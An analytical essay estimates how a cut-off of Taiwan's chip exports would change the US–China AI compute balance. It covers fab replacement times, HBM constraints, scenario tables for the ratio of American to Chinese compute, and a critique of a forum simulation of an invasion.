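If a war destroyed TSMC's fabs, rivals would need years to replace them, according to CFR, which doesn't say how many. *How the computer chip shortage could incite a US conflict with China* (2022), a news report on a war game about chips, quotes a vaguer judgment that matching Taiwan's expertise is "years away, if it is even possible".

TSMC will have spent about $229 billion on plants and equipment from 2021 through 2026 if it meets this year's budget. A rough estimate could assume that rivals would have to spend the same amount, and that their last fab would then take three to five years to build and bring to full production.

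| Rivals' yearly spending | Time to spend $229 billion | Time to replace TSMC |
|---|---|---|
| $62 billion (TSMC's 2026 budget) | 3.7 years | 7 to 9 years |
| $20 billion (Intel's 2026 budget) | 11.4 years | 14 to 16 years |

The estimate may be too long, because some of TSMC's money went to Arizona and Japan and a company would start its last fab before spending everything. It may also be too short, because it assumes that rivals would build and run fabs as well as TSMC does, and because toolmakers could not fill every order at once.

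Replacing only the accelerators would take less time. The world added roughly 30 million H100e in 2026, or about 13 million Blackwell GPUs. Making their logic dies would take about 52,000 wafers a month, close to what TSMC plans to make in its first two Arizona fabs by late 2028 or 2029. Packaging them would take about 72,000 CoWoS wafers a month. If American packaging lines started at 20,000 wafers a month in early 2028 and grew by 80% a year, as TSMC's did on average in Taiwan, they would reach 72,000 in spring 2030.

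So the United States might get back to the world's 2026 output of accelerators in about 2030, if South Korean memory still arrived and the Phoenix fabs made nothing else. Phone and computer makers would strongly oppose using the fabs only for accelerators. Bloomberg estimates that Apple could lose more than 90% of its iPhone sales in a war. Intel could help less than its size suggests, because PC makers would want it to replace the processors that AMD and Apple get from TSMC. Returning to the 2026 level would also mean less by then, since just two more years of growth at the recent rate would have raised output sixfold.

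### Whether the chips protect Taiwan

Many people have long thought that Taiwan's chip industry helps keep the peace. Their theory, the "silicon shield", is that China will not attack factories its own economy needs.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, argue that American export controls have weakened the protection Taiwan gets from its chip industry. China can no longer freely buy the leading AI chips made in Taiwan, so it has less to lose if the supply stops, while the United States depends on those chips for its lead in AI. If Chinese leaders feared that this lead was about to become permanent, an attack could both bring unification closer and slow American AI progress. They would also have a reason to act soon, because the new plants in Arizona will make an attack less damaging to American AI. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick doubt that the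 United States will be meaningfully independent of Taiwan before 2030.

They write that Taiwan is above all a political matter for Beijing, and they do not claim that AI would be China's main reason for an attack. They add that outsiders do not know whether Xi Jinping believes human-level AI is close. China's weak economy and the uncertain state of its armed forces are reasons to wait.

CFR argued in about 2023 that chips matter less to whether China attacks Taiwan than either side of this debate supposes. China wanted Taiwan long before the island made chips, so it would not invade to get the fabs. But its reliance on the fabs would not deter it either if it thought it was about to lose Taiwan permanently. CFR expects that China would almost certainly attack and accept the consequences if Taiwan formally declared independence.

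The two arguments are easier to reconcile than they look because CFR explains why China might go to war at all, while Powers-Riggs and Bresnick ask whether AI could make it act sooner. The weakest part of Powers-Riggs and Bresnick's argument is the claim that China would have little to lose. Export controls cover advanced AI chips, but Chinese factories still use many other Taiwanese chips, which is one reason Bloomberg expects a blockade to hurt China's economy far more than America's. China would also endanger its own shipping, since 58% of its seaborne imports passed through the Taiwan Strait in 2024, according to a CSIS trade study cited in IANS's *China to face huge economic costs if Taiwan Strait is blocked* (2026).

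An attack also would not disable the accelerators already in American data centers, so it would slow American AI enough to matter only if the United States still needed several more years of chip production.

Goldstein (2026) warns in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* that the shield could also trap the United States. A country that cannot replace Taiwan's chips has a strong reason to fight for the island, but the fighting would probably stop the chip supply it was meant to protect.

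### How likely a crisis is

In the autumn of 2026, American officials thought China was unlikely to invade Taiwan before 2028. They cited delays in China's military preparations, partly caused by anti-corruption campaigns, and China's hopes for Taiwan's 2028 election, according to the Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (October 1, 2026). China might consider force after the election if the Democratic Progressive Party, which it regards as separatist, won again.

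In February 2026 Bloomberg Economics judged both a war and a total blockade unlikely for now. Of its five scenarios for the next five years, it thought the most likely was a further rise in tension short of a major crisis, which could include Chinese attempts to control more of the sea and air around Taiwan. The coast guard patrols later that year fit that description.

These judgments don't include percentages, and they could change quickly. In 2021 Philip Davidson, then the head of the US Indo-Pacific Command, told the Senate that the threat could materialise within six years. Swift thinks this drew too much attention to 2027 and that analysts spend too long estimating how likely each kind of attack is. The dates still matter for chips, because if the danger rises after Taiwan votes in 2028, that will be just as the first American packaging lines open and about two years before they could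 package as many accelerators as the world made in 2026.

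## How losing Taiwan would change the US–China balance

If a war or blockade stopped Taiwan's chip exports, both China and the United States would lose supply, because many of the accelerators China uses also come from Taiwan. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an essay on an internet forum, gives reasons why either country might come out ahead. The United States could keep its lead because it would stop selling chips to China and crack down on smuggling, and it would still have Intel and TSMC's Arizona plant. But China could gain because its own fabs would keep running, and the United States would struggle to stop them without bombing. The essay leaves the question open because the answer depends on which country's domestic chip production grows faster.

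### How fast the American lead could shrink

Suppose the United States has a stock of $U$ when the cut-off begins and adds $u$ a year afterwards, while China has $C$ and adds $c$ a year. The ratio of American to Chinese compute falls to a level $r$ after

$$t = \frac{U - rC}{rc - u}\ \text{years}$$

The formula applies only if $r$ is below the starting ratio and $rc$ is greater than $u$. Otherwise the ratio is already at or below $r$, or the United States is adding enough to keep it from falling to $r$.

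For example, suppose the United States starts with 10 units of compute and adds none, while China starts with 1 and adds 0.5 a year. The ratio of US to Chinese compute falls from ten to five after $(10 - 5)/(2.5 - 0) = 2$ years, when China has 2 units. China would draw level 18 years after the start, because it would have to add nine units at 0.5 a year. So a large lead can halve quickly but take much longer to disappear.

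### What China would lose

China gets its AI compute in four ways. ChinaTalk estimated how much each contributed to its total of 2.8 million H100e:

| Source of China's compute | H100e | Effect of losing Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | Existing chips keep working, new ones stop |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | Existing chips keep working, smugglers can get only used or stored ones |
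| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | Production continues, with less foreign memory and equipment |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | Access could end within days |

About two-thirds of this compute came from foreign accelerators, nearly all of which passed through Taiwan. The rented chips are the only ones China could lose immediately. Many are in Southeast Asia, some of them in data centers that Chinese companies built. The United States would therefore need help from governments there to cut off access.

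Smuggling chips into China would become harder because it depends on a steady supply of new chips. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If TSMC stopped producing, smugglers would have to buy accelerators that data centers wanted to keep.

Even Huawei's Ascend chips have relied on foreign parts. According to Epoch AI, a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip in 2025, found logic dies from TSMC and HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. Before American export controls took effect, Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks, enough for one to two million Ascends. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026.

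Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, with a combined computing power of 880,000 H100e. About 510,000 of the chips use foreign HBM from the stockpile or from smugglers. Another 240,000 use Chinese HBM, and 750,000 use a slower kind of memory that CXMT can probably supply. Without foreign HBM, the combined computing power would be about 500,000 H100e. But the stockpile is running out anyway, so a cut-off in 2027 would take less HBM from Huawei than a cut-off in 2026.

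Equipment could be a more lasting problem for China. Goujon and colleagues report that foreign companies still hold about three-quarters of China's market for chipmaking tools. SMIC and CXMT depend on foreign firms to maintain their machines. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress in 2026, would press the Netherlands and Japan to stop servicing China's most advanced tools and selling parts for them. A war over Taiwan would probably bring similar restrictions even without the bill. The machines would then deteriorate, although Chinese toolmakers are growing quickly and could supply replacements for some of them.

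### How much China could still make

Estimates of Chinese AI chip production vary widely, even for past years. Domino Theory put Huawei's 2025 output at roughly 200,000 Ascend chips, while Epoch AI estimated 800,000. Forecasts differ even more, mainly because some count only logic dies and others also consider memory.

SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* expected SMIC to have capacity for 80,000 advanced wafers a month in 2027, four times the planned size of TSMC's first Phoenix fab. If SMIC used all of that capacity for Huawei's Ascend chips, it could make tens of millions of logic dies a year. But Epoch AI estimates that if all of Huawei's high-bandwidth memory came from China, Huawei could make only about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, roughly 1% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make.

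A reasonable central value for $c$ is 1 million H100e a year for all of China. This is between the roughly 600,000 that China could have made in 2026 without foreign HBM and about 1.5 million in 2028. Both of those figures are based on Epoch AI's estimates for Huawei, plus an allowance for other Chinese designers.

These figures use the chips' rated speeds, which probably overstate how well Chinese chips perform. The 910C is rated at about 77% of an H100's speed, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reports that DeepSeek's researchers found it performed only 60% as well. Huawei's chips do better, though, on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip moves data to and from its memory, which often limits how fast it can run a trained model. By that measure, Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2028 output at 2.8 million H100 equivalents.

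### Three American cases

Suppose Taiwan's exports stop at the start of 2027, when the United States has about 40 million H100e and China has about 5 million, excluding the chips it rents abroad. The ratio is eight to one. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) gave a similar ratio of nine to one in October.

In the worst case, the United States gets no new accelerators, so $u$ is zero. If $c$ is 1 million, the ratio would halve to four to one in five years, but China would need 35 years to catch up.

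In the second case, TSMC's Arizona plant keeps making dies, but the United States has no packaging line that can finish them, so the ratio falls just as fast as in the first case. Even after a packaging line opened, the stored dies would have little value at first. If half the plant made Blackwell dies, a line that finished 100,000 GPUs a month could not keep up with the new dies, let alone use the stored ones.

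In the third case, such a line opens at the start of 2028 and adds 2.8 million H100e a year, if HBM still arrives from South Korea. The table shows how long the American lead would take to halve at different levels of Chinese output.

| Chinese output (H100e a year) | Basis | No new US accelerators, or dies without packaging | US packaging from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | Huawei in 2026 without foreign HBM, from Epoch AI | 10 years | Never |
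| 1 million | Central value | 5 years | 14 years |
| 3 million | Six million Ascends, the high case from Goujon and colleagues | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 6 million | The same number at twice the speed, as Huawei plans for its next chip | 10 months | 10 months |

The scenarios in the last two rows are very unlikely in 2027, because they assume China finds enough memory for all its logic dies. They also show that a small American packaging line would help little if China did find that much memory.

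A larger line could stop the ratio from declining. Using the central value for China, the ratio would be 6.7 to one at the start of 2028, and the United States would have to add 6.7 million H100e a year to keep it there. That is about 240,000 GPUs a month, or slightly more than half of what the Phoenix fab could supply if it made only Blackwell dies.

All these cases assume that Taiwan stays closed for years, as it might after a war. A 20-week blockade that idled the fabs could stop new American accelerators for about 15 months. The ratio would then fall only from 8 to about 6.4.

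### Old chips that fail

Worn-out chips barely affect total compute while new ones arrive quickly, but they would matter if Taiwan's supply were cut off. According to Epoch AI, AI hardware generally lasts several years, but experts disagree about how many, so any failure rate is a guess.

If both countries lose a share $f$ of their chips each year and their production stays constant, the ratio reaches $r$ after

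$$t_f = \frac{\ln(1 + ft)}{f}\ \text{years}$$

where $t$ is the answer from the first formula. At an assumed failure rate of 10% a year, the American lead halves in 4.1 years instead of five if the United States gets no new accelerators. By then the American stock has fallen from 40 million H100e to about 27 million. With the small packaging line from 2028, the time falls from 14 years to about nine. Failures hurt the United States more because it has more old chips and, in these cases, fewer new ones for each chip it loses.

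Chips in China could fail at a higher rate than chips in the United States. ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia would not service large clusters of smuggled chips, and it is unclear how well other engineers could repair them. The United States would also have more chips to strip for spare parts.

### If Chinese production grows

China's production would probably not stay constant for five years. In an optimistic calculation for 2030, Epoch AI assumes that Chinese companies start 2 million memory wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM. Huawei could then make 12 million to 18 million H100e that year.

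The next table assumes that China makes 1 million H100e in 2027, 1.5 million in 2028, 4.7 million in 2029 (an interpolation) and 15 million in 2030. The larger American packaging line could package everything the first Phoenix fab made if the fab produced only Blackwell dies, but opening a line that size in early 2028 would be extremely difficult.

| End of year | China's stock | Ratio with no new US accelerators | Ratio with 100,000 GPUs a month from 2028 | Ratio with 420,000 a month from 2028 |
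|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5.0 million | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 2027 | 6.0 million | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 2028 | 7.5 million | 5.3 | 5.7 | 6.9 |
| 2029 | 12.2 million | 3.3 | 3.7 | 5.2 |
| 2030 | 27.2 million | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.8 |

The strongest case that China would gain is that little would change for two years, and then the US lead would shrink quickly.

But the growth depends on CXMT and its rivals buying and maintaining huge numbers of machines, many of them foreign. If a war cut off parts and servicing, production might shrink instead. If production began at 1 million H100e in 2027 and fell by a fifth each year, China would never add more than 5 million H100e in total. Even with no new American accelerators, the ratio would still be about five to one at the end of 2030.

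China's access to foreign chipmaking tools could therefore affect the balance more than American packaging does. In these examples, that access lowers the 2030 ratio from 5 to 1.5 if the United States adds nothing. Packaging everything from the first Phoenix fab raises it to 2.8. A US government preparing for a crisis would have reason to work on both, but restrictions on tools would need Dutch and Japanese support, and China could retaliate by withholding materials that toolmakers need.

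If the two countries disabled each other's fabs, neither would add many accelerators, and the United States would keep roughly its original lead. A peace settlement could help China more. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests that Washington might loosen export controls or let China use TSMC's or ASML's technology in return for an end to the crisis.

### A crisis in 2027 or in 2030

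If a crisis came in 2027, the United States would not yet have a packaging line for the dies it makes in Arizona, and China would not yet be able to make much high-bandwidth memory (HBM). By 2030 both countries could be much better prepared.

The table shows how long the US lead would take to halve under two assumptions. The first is that both countries' stocks of AI compute have grown sevenfold by the start of 2030, to 280 million H100e in the United States and 35 million in China, which would be slower growth than in 2025. The second is that TSMC's Arizona campus is complete, has enough packaging nearby and can supply up to 58 million H100e a year.

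| China's yearly output in 2030 | No new US accelerators | Half of Arizona's output | All of Arizona's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 million H100e | 2.3 years | 4.5 years | 70 years |
| 3 million H100e | 12 years | Lead grows | Lead grows |

If American packaging is still not ready in 2030 and China's memory makers have succeeded, a cut-off would halve the US lead more than twice as fast as one in 2027. If the Arizona campus is complete, a cut-off would barely change the ratio of American to Chinese compute for many years. The United States would still have far less compute than it could have had with Taiwan, but so would China if it had been importing or smuggling Taiwanese chips.

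China therefore has mixed incentives over timing. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that the new Arizona plants give it a reason to act soon. But if it did, it would start a long cut-off with very little domestic HBM. The American lead would be most at risk once Chinese memory production had grown rapidly but American packaging had not, perhaps around 2029 if the Arizona projects ran late.

### An early simulation

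In 2025 a forum post, *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, tried to estimate how an invasion would affect the AI race. ("ASI" means artificial superintelligence.) The post reran *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published that April. In it, two fictional companies race each other, OpenBrain from the United States and DeepCent from China.

The simulation starts in May 2025, when OpenBrain has about nine times DeepCent's compute. OpenBrain's compute then grows 3.4-fold a year and DeepCent's fivefold. In May 2026 China pools its companies' chips, which multiplies DeepCent's compute by 2.5. An invasion of Taiwan cuts the compute OpenBrain adds to one-eighteenth of what it would have been, but the US government gives OpenBrain its American rivals' chips, which also multiplies its compute by 2.5. In January 2027 China steals OpenBrain's best model,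 which lets DeepCent catch up on any research it has missed.

The post uses two rules for how progress depends on compute. Under the first, progress is proportional to the square root of compute, so four times the compute doubles the speed. An invasion in March 2026 leaves the United States three months ahead, and one in November 2026 leaves it eight months ahead. Under the second, progress is proportional to compute itself, and the two companies reach equal progress 37 months after May 2025 if the invasion comes in March, or 41 months after if it comes in November.

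These results depend heavily on an inconsistency. The text assumes that an invasion would leave both countries with only their domestic chips, but the code reduces only OpenBrain's supply. DeepCent's compute keeps growing fivefold a year as if nothing had happened. Changing that one assumption for the November invasion gives very different dates for when DeepCent would have more compute:

| Cut in the compute DeepCent adds | Time after the invasion until DeepCent has more compute |
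|---|---|
| None, as in the post | 13 months |
| Two-thirds, similar to the foreign share in ChinaTalk's estimate | 22 months |
| Divided by 18, the same as OpenBrain's | 51 months |

Even the longer times are probably too short. Once DeepCent had all of China's chips, its compute could grow only as fast as the country's supply, and Huawei's production did not quite double between 2025 and 2026. The post also overestimated the American supply by assuming that OpenBrain would keep receiving some new chips immediately after the invasion, but no American packaging line could have finished Arizona's dies in late 2026.

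Both invasion dates have now passed without an invasion. The simulation remains useful for its attention to pooling, which the national ratio leaves out.

### Who controls the chips

A country's total compute matters less to an AI race if it is split among many companies. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* explains that China could catch up with a leading American company by putting more of its chips into one project. In *AI 2027*, China has 15% of the world's compute and puts two-thirds of that into one national project.

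The same share of China's stock at the end of 2026 would be about 3.3 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100e at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million then operating worldwide. If their share stayed the same in 2026, they would have averaged 3 million to 4 million each by the end of the year. China could therefore have matched the average of these three American labs without making any new chips.

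Google would be harder to match. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) put Google's holdings at about a quarter of the world's AI compute, and its AI lab, Google DeepMind, probably used slightly under half of that share.

The United States could respond by pooling two-thirds of its own chips, about 27 million H100e, which would restore its eight-to-one lead. Five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI compute, so the government would have relatively few owners to deal with, but it would have to take chips away from paying customers and persuade or force rivals to work together. Parrack considers a scenario in which China could pool its compute and the United States could not. In the first months of a Taiwan crisis, that would help China more than several years of Huawei's production at its current rate.
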